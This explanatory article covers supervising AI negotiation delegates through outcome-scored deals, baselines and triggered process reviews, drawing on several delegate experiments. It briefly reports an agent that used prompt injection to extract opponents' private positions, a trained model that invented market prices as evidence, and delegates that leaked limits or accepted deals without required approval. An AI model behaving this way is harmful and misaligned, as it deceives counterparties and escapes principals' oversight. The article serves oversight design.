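# Outcome-triggered process review for AI negotiation delegates

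## Negotiation delegates and the idea of a triggered review

An AI negotiation delegate is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains and closes deals for a person or firm, called the principal. The counterparty is the other side of the deal and may be a human or another AI system. The supplier is the company that builds or provides the delegate, not the seller of the goods the delegate is buying. Outcome-triggered process review is one way for a principal to supervise a delegate. Every deal is scored when it closes, and an abnormally bad or suspiciously good score triggers an audit of how the delegate decided.

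Some large firms already let delegates sign contracts, but the rules for supervising them are less developed. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies using AI to negotiate binding contracts in volumes no human team could handle. IT-Online's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, in which only 18% of organisations had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a human must approve.

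The volume also matters because a principal who finds a delegate's fault once can prevent it in many future deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a firm bargain with sellers it could never afford to approach one by one, and that systematic errors then multiply across deals along with the gains. A human buyer's bad habit spoils only that buyer's deals, but the same fault in a delegate can spoil every purchase of that kind.

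Nobody appears to have published a field trial of the whole regime on AI delegates, so the case for it relies on laboratory experiments and older practice in other fields. Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians review cases that ended in death or complications. Trading firms use surveillance software that flags unusual trades for a compliance officer to examine.

### One purchase in numbers

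Suppose a firm needs 200 office chairs and hands the purchase to its delegate. The firm would pay at most $120 a chair, and the seller would accept no less than $80. These figures are the parties' reservation prices, the worst price each would take before giving up on the deal. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the $40 difference per chair is the surplus they are bargaining over.

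If the delegate closes at $90, the firm pays $30 less than its limit, out of a possible $40, so its surplus share is 30/40, or 0.75. At $110 the share would be 0.25, and at $120 it would be 0, because the seller would get the full $40. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents represent a user, uses the same measure, called "outcome optimality". In its marketplace task, four models acted as buyers against an AI seller whose opening offer always exceeded the buyer's limit. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, and all four models got a share at or near zero.

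Researchers can calculate that share because they choose both reservation prices. A firm buying real chairs knows its own $120 but can only guess at the seller's $80. In live use, the principal therefore has to compare the price with a baseline, the expected result for this kind of deal, such as the about $100 that the firm might usually pay for similar chairs.

### A bad result and a bad decision

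The price shows how the deal turned out but not whether the delegate negotiated sensibly, as four hypothetical versions of the purchase illustrate.

In one version the delegate collects three quotes, opens low, concedes slowly and closes at $90. The process is sound and the result good.

In another case, the delegate does all the same things, but a factory fire has left only one seller with stock, and that seller will not go below $116. The branch opens on Monday and $116 is still under the firm's limit, so the delegate accepts. The result is bad even though the process is as sound as before.

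Now suppose the delegate writes in its second message that its client can pay up to $120. The seller asks for $120 and gets it. Disclosing the limit was a fault in the process, and the result was also bad.

Finally, the delegate takes the first offer it receives, without seeking a second quote or making a counter-offer. The offer is $88, the best price of the four, because the seller happens to be clearing a warehouse.

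The $120 deal closely resembles one in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which had 17 openly downloadable models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. One model, seeking a credit on an internet bill, told the company that its client would accept nothing under $145, and the deal closed at exactly $145. The experiment's design partly determined this outcome, because Liu had programmed the counterparty to offer any limit the delegate disclosed and to hold there, whereas real counterparties are often less quick to exploit a disclosure.

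The last two purchases are process failures, meaning that the way the delegate decided was faulty given what it knew at the time, regardless of the result. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that information available only after a decision cannot have improved it, and so has no direct bearing on its quality. They accept that someone who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the decision was poor, and they remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. An outcome trigger turns that habit into a rule by using the result to choose which deals to review. Once the reviewer has the record of what the delegate knew, the result adds little to the assessment.

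Microsoft's researchers sorted their test negotiations into much the same four categories. They scored process by the share of decision points at which the agent did what a simple "reasonable agent" procedure would have done, and split both the process and outcome scores at 0.5. They called good results robust if the process was diligent and lucky if it wasn't, and poor results ineffective if the process was diligent and negligent if it wasn't. In the marketplace task, GPT-4.1 was negligent 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90% of cases. On that evidence, most of the three stronger models' bad deals came from a diligent process, which would make a bad price a poor sign of a fault. But the 0.5 threshold is lenient. A delegate could make one ruinous move in ten and still count as diligent, and a process reviewer would presumably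 be stricter.

### How the regime runs

1. The deal closes, and the principal's system stores the record: the messages, the quotes, the instructions and limits in force at the time, and whatever the delegate logged of its own reasoning.

2. The system scores the deal against its baseline. The outcome score is the distance from the baseline in standard deviations (a standard deviation being a measure of how widely results of this kind usually scatter), with a plus sign when the principal did better than expected. If chair prices scatter around $100 with a standard deviation of $8, the purchase at $116 scores −2 and the one at $88 scores +1.5.

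3. The system compares the score with the threshold, the value at which the trigger fires. With a threshold of −1.5, any deal at that score or below goes to review. A principal can set a second threshold at the top of the scale. PYMNTS describes a contest that MIT researchers ran, with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one high performer got its opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, meaning text planted in a message so that the receiving model treats it as an instruction. A firm whose delegate bargains like that has an excellent price and possibly a lawsuit.

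4. A reviewer reads the record and judges how the delegate decided, on what it knew then. This is the process review, and it is the expensive step.

5. The reviewer gives a verdict, and a remedy follows if the process was faulty. The principal might rewrite the delegate's instructions, lower the amount it may commit without approval, or send the fault to the supplier to fix.

The contract is usually binding by the time the review takes place, so the review does little for the deal that triggered it and mainly benefits later ones.

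A review may also find that the delegate bargained well but was poorly briefed. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents interviewed employees for about five minutes and then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Strictly speaking, the delegate's process in such a case is sound unless it should have asked for more information, and the right remedy is a fuller brief.

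### Four other ways to check a delegate

The simplest alternative is to judge a delegate by results alone, keeping it if its prices are good and replacing it if they are not. This takes almost no effort and works surprisingly well for choosing between delegates in bulk. In Liu's experiment, ranking the models by how often they reached a deal gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they got the right outcome without breaching a duty to the principal (rank correlation 0.90).

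It works badly for the single deal. Of the 13,755 agreements those models reached, 48% involved a breach, such as accepting without a required approval or disclosing a confidence, and 29% of the breaching agreements still ended on better terms than the principal's limit. That limit is a low bar, so beating it does not make them good deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that would have seemed able to stand in for human negotiators if judged by results alone, but traded quite differently. It recommends also measuring procedure and whether the agent's strategy fits the intent and risk tolerance of the person concerned.

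People who see only results also misjudge decisions in a predictable direction. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a heart operation that kills 8% of those who have it, and asked them to rate the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, even though the odds were the same in both versions. A principal who judges by results would punish the delegate for the factory fire and reward it for the warehouse clearance.

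Reviewing every deal avoids this and catches faults whatever price was agreed. But it takes reviewers' time, and a firm that bought a delegate to handle more deals than its staff could manage would lose the time it had saved. Software can do part of the work. Liu automatically checked every agreement for unauthorised acceptances and disclosed limits, but this was easier because Liu had planted the secrets and knew what the principal would have approved. It is harder to write a rule for whether a concession came too early.

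A random audit reviews the process behind deals chosen at random, whatever their outcome. The sample represents all deals, so the principal learns how common process failures are, including those that never show in the price. If failures are rare, however, reviewers spend most of their effort on deals with nothing wrong.

A firm can also wait for complaints, which is probably the default where no rules have been set. This takes no work until somebody complains, and that person may know things that no price score contains, for instance that the chairs do not fit the desks. But somebody has to notice the problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees traded personal belongings without asking their owners to approve anything, and in some runs of the market a weaker model represented half the participants. The same broken bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, sold for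 $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the weaker model's results when shown both sets. The median item cost $12, and a purchasing department would surely watch its money more closely than employees selling their own belongings. But it would do so by comparing prices with past prices, which is already a way of scoring deals.

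Triggered review uses the easily computed score from the first of these methods, and reviewers examine only the deals with abnormal scores. It will therefore miss some faulty deals because their scores look normal.

### Counting the trigger's mistakes

With the threshold at −1.5, the four chair purchases come out as follows.

| Price | Process | Outcome score | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
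| $90 | sound | +1.25 | silent | rightly left alone |
| $116 | sound | −2 | fires | false alarm |
| $120 | faulty | −2.5 | fires | failure caught |
| $88 | faulty | +1.5 | silent | missed failure |

A false alarm is a deal sent to review even though its process was sound, and it takes up a reviewer's time. A missed failure is a deal with a process failure that never went to review, so the fault may go on to harm later deals.

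Four rates describe how a trigger performs over many deals. Sensitivity is the share of process failures that the trigger catches. Specificity is the share of soundly decided deals that it does not flag. Predictive value is the share of triggered deals in which review finds a process failure. It affects reviewers most directly because it determines how often opening a record is worthwhile. The base rate is the share of all deals that contain a process failure, detected or not.

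Sensitivity and predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of failures caught as their numerator. Sensitivity divides that number by all failures, and predictive value divides it by all the deals the trigger sent to review. A trigger that fired on every deal would have perfect sensitivity, but its predictive value would only equal the base rate of failures.

Putting numbers on these rates requires a larger example than the four chair purchases, such as a firm whose delegate closes 1,000 purchases a month, 50 of which contain a process failure. In this example, the outcome scores of soundly decided deals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of faulty deals follow the same distribution, but with a mean of −1.5. Faulty deals score worse on average, but the two curves overlap, so some faulty deals score better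 than some sound ones.

All of these figures are invented. The base rate of 5% is far below the 48% that Liu found, but his models were mostly small, used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and faced counterparties programmed to exploit every slip, so his figure is a poor guide to how a commercial delegate would do when buying chairs. Liu's results don't establish the gap of 1.5 standard deviations either. He measured the effect of one fault in two models, and found that a single sentence disclosing the principal's limit cost about 0.3 of the achievable surplus when both versions of the negotiation ended in a deal. Converting that into standard deviations would require knowing how much the results of a firm's ordinary deals vary, which depends on the kind of purchase. The two curves are given equal width for convenience, but real faults probably range from trivial to ruinous, which would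 spread the faulty scores more widely than the sound ones.

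## What counts as an anomalous deal

To draw the bell curves in that example, the firm must already have given every deal an outcome score. That score depends on the choice of baseline, which largely determines which deals look abnormal.

### From price to score

A principal who knows both reservation prices can calculate the surplus share exactly. For a buyer, the formula is:

surplus share = (buyer's limit − price paid) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

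For a seller, the numerator is the price received minus the seller's limit. A share below 0 means the delegate went past its principal's limit, and a share above 1 means the counterparty agreed to a loss.

Outside a laboratory, the principal rarely knows the denominator. A seller that admits it would accept $80 can expect an offer of $80, so it has good reason to hide its minimum, and a claim such as "this is my final price" is weak evidence of what that minimum is. The seller may not have a fixed minimum, since what it would accept depends on its stock and its other customers.

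A wrong guess about the seller's lowest acceptable price can reverse the verdict. The chair purchase at $110 has a surplus share of 0.25 if the seller would have gone down to $80. If the seller would only have gone down to $105, the delegate captured $10 of a possible $15, a share of 0.67.

The outcome score avoids the problem by leaving the seller's limit out. For a purchase:

outcome score = (expected price − price paid) / usual spread

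For a purchase, the score is the expected price minus the actual price, divided by the usual spread. For a sale, it is the actual price minus the expected price, divided by the usual spread. The usual spread is the standard deviation of actual prices around the expected price in comparable deals. Suppose a delegate books a van repair for $590 when the firm expected to pay $500, and such repairs have a spread of $40. The score is (500 − 590) / 40, or −2.25. The score measures how unusual the price is, and a price can be unusual even when the delegate captured most of the surplus available that day.

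Large purchases vary in price by more dollars than small ones, so a firm that buys both van repairs and vans should either measure the spread in percentages or keep a separate spread for each. A short history also makes the expected price itself uncertain. If $500 is the average of only four past repairs, the standard deviation of the gap between a new price and that average is $40 × √(1 + 1/4), or about $45, and the score moves closer to zero, to about −2.0. Four repairs are also too few to estimate the $40 spread reliably.

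### Four baselines

Suppose the firm had authorised up to $650 for the van repair. Local garages usually charge $500, a bargaining model predicts $460, and other delegates with the same instructions paid $580 on average. If the spread is $40 in each case, the $590 deal scores as follows.

| Baseline | Expected price | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own limit | $650 | +1.5 |
| Market comparables | $500 | −2.25 |
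| Equilibrium of a bargaining model | $460 | −3.25 |
| Other delegates' results | $580 | −0.25 |

With a threshold of −1.5, two of these baselines would send the deal to review and two would not.

The principal's own limit is the easiest standard to use because it exists for every deal, including one-off purchases with no history. But a score against it depends mostly on how generous the limit was. A stricter absolute standard can flag too many deals to be useful. In the Microsoft marketplace test, all four models captured almost none of the surplus, so a rule requiring a fifth of it would have flagged nearly every deal.

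The limit works better as a hard check alongside the score. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models, all instructed to reject any contract that would lose them money. In the weakest tier, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning accounted for nearly all of these contracts. A few lines of arithmetic on each contract would catch such losses without a baseline.

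### Comparables, and how brokers use them

Market comparables are the prices other buyers paid for similar things at about the same time. Stockbrokers check their own prices against these because regulators require "best execution", which means seeking the most favourable terms for a client's order.

In the United States the rule comes from FINRA, which oversees brokers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* restates the rule that a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the client's price is as favourable as conditions allow. A firm that does not examine orders individually must review the quality of its prices at least every quarter, separately for each security and type of order. It must also compare its prices with those competing markets offered, including markets it does not use. For a purchasing delegate, the equivalent comparison would include sellers it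 never approached. Otherwise a delegate that always buys from the same expensive supplier will look normal.

Brokers also have an unusually good benchmark in the national best bid and offer, the best prices displayed across US exchanges at a given moment. But FINRA warns that matching the best displayed price may not satisfy the duty, particularly for small automated orders. In a consultation that closed on 25 September 2026, it also asked firms whether an average price over a short period might sometimes be a better benchmark.

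The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/825* (2026) comes closer to an outcome trigger. It requires an investment firm to decide in advance how far its prices may deviate from reference data, and then to test a representative sample of orders in each class of financial instrument. If the monitoring shows that the firm is breaking its own execution policy or its legal duty to clients, the firm must reassess the policy without waiting for the annual assessment. The trigger is therefore persistent poor results, and one bad trade need not set off a reassessment. A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on order execution policies under MiFID II* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 12 August 2026 but applies only from 12 February 2028, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

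Two of its provisions would suit delegates well. When a firm trades against its own client, it must check the price against the current market price of the same instrument. If there is no reliable market price, the firm uses the prices of similar instruments, and it may use an internal pricing model only if those are unreliable too. This order gives the firm less room to invent a flattering benchmark.

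The European Commission also requires narrow classes, because poor prices are hard to detect in a class that mixes different kinds of items. Suppose a firm puts $100 office chairs and an equal number of $40 stools in one class, and the prices of each product have a standard deviation of $8. The class averages $70, with a standard deviation of about $31. A stool bought at $80, twice the normal price, would score −0.3 in the mixed class and −5 in a class of its own.

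For many purchases, the comparable deals will be few, old or slightly different from what the delegate bought. A firm may buy chairs twice a year, whereas thousands of identical shares are traded every minute.

### What a bargaining model predicts

When there are no comparable deals, game theory can supply an expected result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared the performance of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with an equilibrium in 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit bargained over a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who could resell at 60 per unit. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced a deal's value by a factor both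 knew.

The equilibrium predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. All nine models also split the surplus closer to evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, the models playing buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When delay cost the seller more, they got 70.9%, compared with about 91%. A principal who scored a buying delegate against this equilibrium would find its results suspiciously good when delay hurt the buyer more and disappointing when delay hurt the seller more, even though the delegate bargained the same way in both cases.

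The result also depends on which model is on the other side. When the researchers paired leading models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 33.6% of the surplus against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but only 21.0% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A firm may not know which model it is facing, so it may be unable to adjust its baseline for this.

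Much of the variation in deals is unexplained even when the conditions are known. When each model negotiated against itself, four factors (the level of demand, who made the first offer, each side's patience and the model's tier) explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Part of the rest reflects differences between companies' models, which the calculation left out. But a live baseline would usually have less information than this calculation did, and its spread would be wide.

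A result that matches the theory does not show that the delegate followed the theory, either. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two small Llama models bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. With each model, the bidder who valued the item most won it in all 30 trials, so a score based on who won would rate the two models equally. But the winner bid its true value in all 30 trials with one model and in only one trial with the other.

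An equilibrium is therefore more useful for testing a delegate before deployment, when the firm controls both sides, than for scoring live deals. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how other delegates behave.

### Other delegates, and a market run four times

A peer baseline compares a delegate with others doing the same job. If they all buy the same thing from the same seller, they face the same hidden reservation price, and the firm no longer has to guess it. But a fault that all the peers share becomes part of the baseline. Every model in the supply-chain experiment gave away surplus when the seller was under time pressure, so a buyer's share of 71% would look normal among them, even though it is 20 points below what the buyer could have had in theory.

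The same thing happens when a firm uses its delegate's own past deals as the baseline. In the earlier example, sound deals scored 0 on average and faulty ones −1.5. If 5% of the past deals contain the fault, a typical faulty deal still scores about −1.35. If half of them contain it, the average falls to −0.75, the standard deviation rises to 1.25, and a typical faulty deal scores only −0.6. If all of them contain it, a typical faulty deal scores 0.

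Project Deal, a market in which agents traded employees' belongings, came close to ideal conditions for a peer comparison. In December 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model interview the 69 participants about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Anthropic gave each participant an agent with $100 to spend, then ran the market four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everybody in two of the markets. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the other three were for comparison. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants later met to hand over the goods.

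Many items sold in more than one market, so each item's price in one market could serve as a baseline for its price in another. Like the broken bicycle, a lab-grown ruby sold for more with an Opus seller ($65) than with a Haiku seller ($35). Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic cautions that the figures may overstate the effect if Opus also picked better opportunities.

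Differences of this size are easier to see in an average than in a single deal. On the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011), which implies that the individual price differences had a standard deviation of about $9. Measured in those standard deviations, an average Haiku sale would score about −0.4 against the Opus price for the same item, far from a threshold of −1.5. A trigger that examined one deal at a time would miss most of the weaker model's disadvantage, but a monthly average for each model would have a good chance of revealing it.

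The participants' almost identical fairness ratings for the two models are weak evidence that people did not notice the weaker model's disadvantage. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so ratings of unfairness in opposite directions could average out near the middle. But the participants' other answers also suggest that they did not notice. Opus users were only 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Among people who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus and 11 preferred the weaker model, which could also be chance.

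A trigger based on complaints would therefore have revealed little, since both models' clients would probably have complained at similar rates. Any real client would also see less than the participants, who had seen the results of all four markets.

### Allowing for difficult deals

If the baseline ignores how hard a deal was, reviewers will blame the delegate for the difficulty. In Project Deal, sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item than other sellers. Nearly all of that gap came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews, which averaged about $26 more. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect.

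Hospital statisticians call this kind of allowance risk adjustment. They compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected given how old and ill its patients were, and flag hospitals where the ratio is abnormal. Gattellari, Goumas and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios*, tested how far the flags depend on the adjustment, using records of 17,700 stroke patients in New South Wales. They first made the usual adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and similar factors, then added the severity of the stroke. Death rates differed greatly with severity. Within 30 days, 5.3% of patients who made their own way to hospital had died, compared with 65.4% of those whom paramedics found least responsive.

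With limits set at roughly two standard deviations, the usual method flagged 23 of 114 hospitals. After the researchers accounted for the severity of patients' illness, 17 of the 23 remained outliers, six did not, and six other hospitals became outliers. Most of the 23 had unusually few deaths. The five with unusually many were the most worrying, and two of them had been flagged only because the usual method left out severity. Five hospitals are too few for a reliable rate.

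More extreme results were more stable. At about 2.5 standard deviations, 10 of the 11 flagged hospitals remained outliers, and at about 3, all 7 did. Rankings were much less dependable. Adding severity moved hospitals by up to 22 places among the 78 with enough patients to rank, and the largest move reflected a difference of one expected death in three years. A firm comparing several delegates would do better to look for large deviations than to publish a ranking.

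The study tested whether hospitals were still flagged under a better statistical model. It did not examine whether the flagged hospitals had treated patients badly. Likewise, a better baseline for a delegate removes some false alarms but cannot replace the process review. In the chair example, a baseline that accounted for the shortage after the factory fire might rise from $100 to $114. The $116 purchase would then score −0.25 instead of −2, and no reviewer would need to open the record.

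The adjustment should also use information that the delegate couldn't have influenced. Gattellari and colleagues used the paramedics' assessment, made before the patient reached hospital, because severity recorded several hours later partly reflects how well the hospital has treated the patient. Similarly, a firm should adjust for the order size, the deadline and the state of the market when the delegate received the task. It shouldn't adjust for the number of quotes the delegate obtained or the hours left when it made its first offer, since poor work could have reduced both. It should also learn of shortages from a source other than the delegate, which could otherwise claim a shortage to excuse a bad deal.

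### What the price leaves out

Price is often only one term of a deal. FINRA tells brokers to also consider speed, the likelihood of completing the order, transaction costs and the customer's needs. A purchasing firm can similarly account for other terms by putting a money value on each one before the negotiation starts. If the $590 van repair comes with next-day service that saves $70 in van hire, its effective price is $520 and its score rises from −2.25 to −0.5.

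Terms also matter because the two sides may value them differently. Albayaydh and Zhao had agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other did the reverse. Their combined value is 400 points if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly. When the models negotiated without a fixed format and reached a deal, they averaged about 75% of the best possible total, roughly what an even split would give. A reviewer who scored one term at a time would find nothing wrong with such a deal.

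Failed negotiations have no price to score. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts them as zero when measuring the value created but leaves them out of the surplus shares, which made little difference there because only 1.1% of negotiations failed. In live use, leaving them out would make a delegate that walked away from every difficult seller look better than it is. Haiku users in Project Deal completed about two fewer deals each than Opus users, a loss that comparing sale prices would miss. But walking away is the right decision when the seller's floor is above the buyer's limit. A reasonable compromise is to review a sample of failed negotiations when their share rises above the usual level for that kind of purchase.

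The firm should also check that a recorded failure is real. In one batch of 30 negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao read the three that their software had marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. The agents had worded or formatted their acceptance in a way the software did not recognise.

Some harm appears only after the deal closes, for instance when the chairs start to break. The stroke researchers counted every death within 30 days, including deaths after discharge from hospital. A firm could similarly rescore each purchase after a fixed period, adding the cost of repairs, returns and late deliveries to the price. A longer period would catch more of this harm, but the delegate could repeat a mistake many times in the meantime.

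When a deal looks suspiciously good, the reviewer should check the data first. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit as the total payment, which would have made the buyer look extremely successful. A good price can also mean that the counterparty made a mistake. Sellers in that experiment accepted payments below their production costs in 1.4% of negotiations, and a real seller who discovers such a loss may cut corners on delivery or dispute the contract. If neither explanation fits, the reviewer should look for deception by the delegate or a defect in the goods.

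Scoring a deal also assumes that the principal wanted the item. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where interviews were kept under ten minutes, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another participant told her agent to buy itself something for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. Both prices may have been normal, and only the owners' instructions and circumstances show that the snowboard was a mistake and the ping-pong balls were not. The snowboard's owner could see the problem immediately, so a firm should still collect complaints, even though they probably wouldn't have revealed the weaker model's worse prices.

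## What a bad deal reveals about how the delegate decided

A baseline settles which deals count as bad. It does not settle whether reviewers should open those records first. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. A faulty process makes results worse on average.
2. Bad results therefore come from a faulty process more often than other results do.
3. A principal who cannot review everything should therefore start with the bad results.

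A fault can lower the average result without being common among the worst results. Even when it is common among them, most of the deals a trigger flags may be sound.

### Whether faults make deals worse

Some faults in how a delegate decides clearly do affect the deal. In Liu's experiment, disclosing the principal's limit in a single sentence cost about 0.3 of the surplus. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, where they trained a small language model to bargain. For tasks about price, they first gave it examples to imitate, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result.

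One of their tasks adapts Microsoft's marketplace. Before training, the model's opening offer as a buyer averaged 96% of its limit, and 62% of its opening messages revealed the limit or mentioned its budget. After training, the opening offer averaged 36% of the limit and the disclosures had almost disappeared. The model's share of the surplus rose from 0.17 to 0.84. Both habits changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but they had clearly been reducing the model's share.

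Microsoft tried to change the process with a version of its prompt that told agents to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in the marketplace and by 0.21 in a scheduling task, while GPT-4.1's scores barely changed. Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, a guide to repeating the test, lists separate instructions for checking information and for pushing back, so a firm could measure how much each one helps its own delegate.

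Other faults improve the price. Hua and colleagues also trained their model to haggle over second-hand goods. After it was given the examples, it cited market prices or comparable goods in 29.6% of its messages as a buyer, up from 3.7%. The task supplied no such prices, and the model made some of them up. Most firms would call invented evidence a process failure, yet it presumably helps the buyer pay less. A review triggered by bad results would miss this, and only a second threshold, for unusually good results, might catch it.

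Faults that weaken the delegate's position make its deals worse for the principal, but faults that take unfair advantage of the counterparty may make them better. The rest of the argument applies only to faults that cost the principal money.

### Bayes' rule on 1,000 purchases

In the earlier example, 50 of the firm's 1,000 monthly purchases were faulty, with outcome scores averaging −1.5 against 0 for sound deals. Suppose the firm sets its threshold at −2. (How to choose that number is the subject of the next section.)

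About 2.3% of sound deals, or 22, score −2 or worse. About 31% of faulty deals, or 15, score that badly, because −2 is only half a standard deviation below their average. The trigger therefore sends 37 deals to review, and reviewers find a fault in about 42% of them.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. It converts the odds of a fault before anyone sees the score into the odds after the trigger has fired:

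odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the trigger fires on faulty deals divided by how often it fires on sound ones. Here it is 0.309 / 0.0228, or about 13.6. Before the trigger fires, the odds that a deal is faulty are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.71 to 1 after it fires, or a probability of 42%.

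Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 purchases are faulty. The trigger distinguishes faulty deals from sound ones as well as before, with a likelihood ratio of 13.6, but it now flags about 3 faulty deals and 23 sound ones, so its predictive value falls to 12%. A firm that corrects the faults it finds should expect this drop. As the delegate improves, a larger share of the flagged records will have nothing wrong in them, and reviewers may conclude that the trigger has stopped working.

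The predictive value depends as much on the size of the fault's effect as on the base rate. The table shows it at a threshold of −2 for three base rates and three gaps between the average sound deal and the average faulty one.

| Base rate | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| 5% | 13% | 42% | 62% |
| 20% | 42% | 77% | 88% |

A firm starting out knows neither number and could plausibly be anywhere in this table. A vendor's claim that most flagged deals turn out to be faulty therefore means little without the base rate of faulty deals in the vendor's sample.

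The 42% is also an average over all flagged deals, and a fault is more likely the worse the score. In the example, the likelihood ratio for a deal with a score of exactly s is e^(−1.5s − 1.125). With a base rate of 5%, a deal at exactly −2 has a 26% chance of containing a fault, and a deal at −3 has a 61% chance. A score of −0.75, halfway between the two averages, leaves the chance at 5%. Reviewers should therefore see the score along with the flag, and start with the worst deals if they may not have time to review them all.

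### Faults that never produce a terrible price

The calculation assumed that faulty deals vary as widely as sound ones. If they vary less, a fault can lower the average result and still be rare among the worst results.

A delegate might sometimes pay the list price without haggling. List prices are a little high but predictable, so these purchases average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 0.13% of them score −2 or worse, compared with 2.3% of sound deals, which include purchases made during factory fires and other shortages. If 50 of the 1,000 purchases have this fault, the trigger flags about 22 sound deals and, in a typical month, no faulty ones. Reviewers would find the fault in about one flagged deal in 320, compared with one in 20 if they picked deals at random.

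This worry seems realistic, because accepting the first offer is a common fault in AI agents. Microsoft reports that in its earlier simulated marketplace, agents took the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. Whether such deals end up in the tail depends on the sellers' opening offers. If a seller opens at an outrageous price, the agent accepts a very bad deal, and the trigger would easily catch the habit.

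### The same bad price from different models

A bad deal's predictive value also depends on which delegate made it. SocialReasoning-Bench, which Microsoft published in May 2026, is useful here because it scores both the result and the process of every negotiation.

Besides the marketplace, it has a calendar task, in which another agent asks for a meeting and the agent under test has to agree on a time for its user. Each free slot has a value to the user between 0 and 1, and the other side's values are the reverse, so the user's best slot is the other side's worst. There are always at least three slots that both could accept, but the opening request always clashes with an existing event in the user's calendar. In both tasks, Gemini 3 Flash plays the counterparty and speaks first, and the negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

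In the calendar task, the outcome score runs from 0 for the possible slot the other side most prefers to 1 for the one the user most prefers. The process score, which Microsoft calls "due diligence", is based on the procedure of a "reasonable agent", which gathers the relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when it has no better options left.

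In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 made negligent deals in 95% of tasks, while the other three models made ineffective ones (diligent but unsuccessful) in roughly 90%. Even if GPT-4.1's remaining 5% of tasks all ended in bad deals reached diligently, 95% of its bad deals would still come from a negligent process. For the other three, even if the remaining 10% were all negligent, only about 10% of bad deals would come from a negligent process. Given equally poor prices, a principal should therefore be almost certain of a fault in GPT-4.1's process and doubt that there was one in the other models'.

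Nearly all the deals were bad, so learning that a particular one had a bad price hardly changes the odds of either conclusion. The models differ in their base rates. A firm that runs more than one delegate should therefore estimate the base rate separately for each, and estimate it again when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

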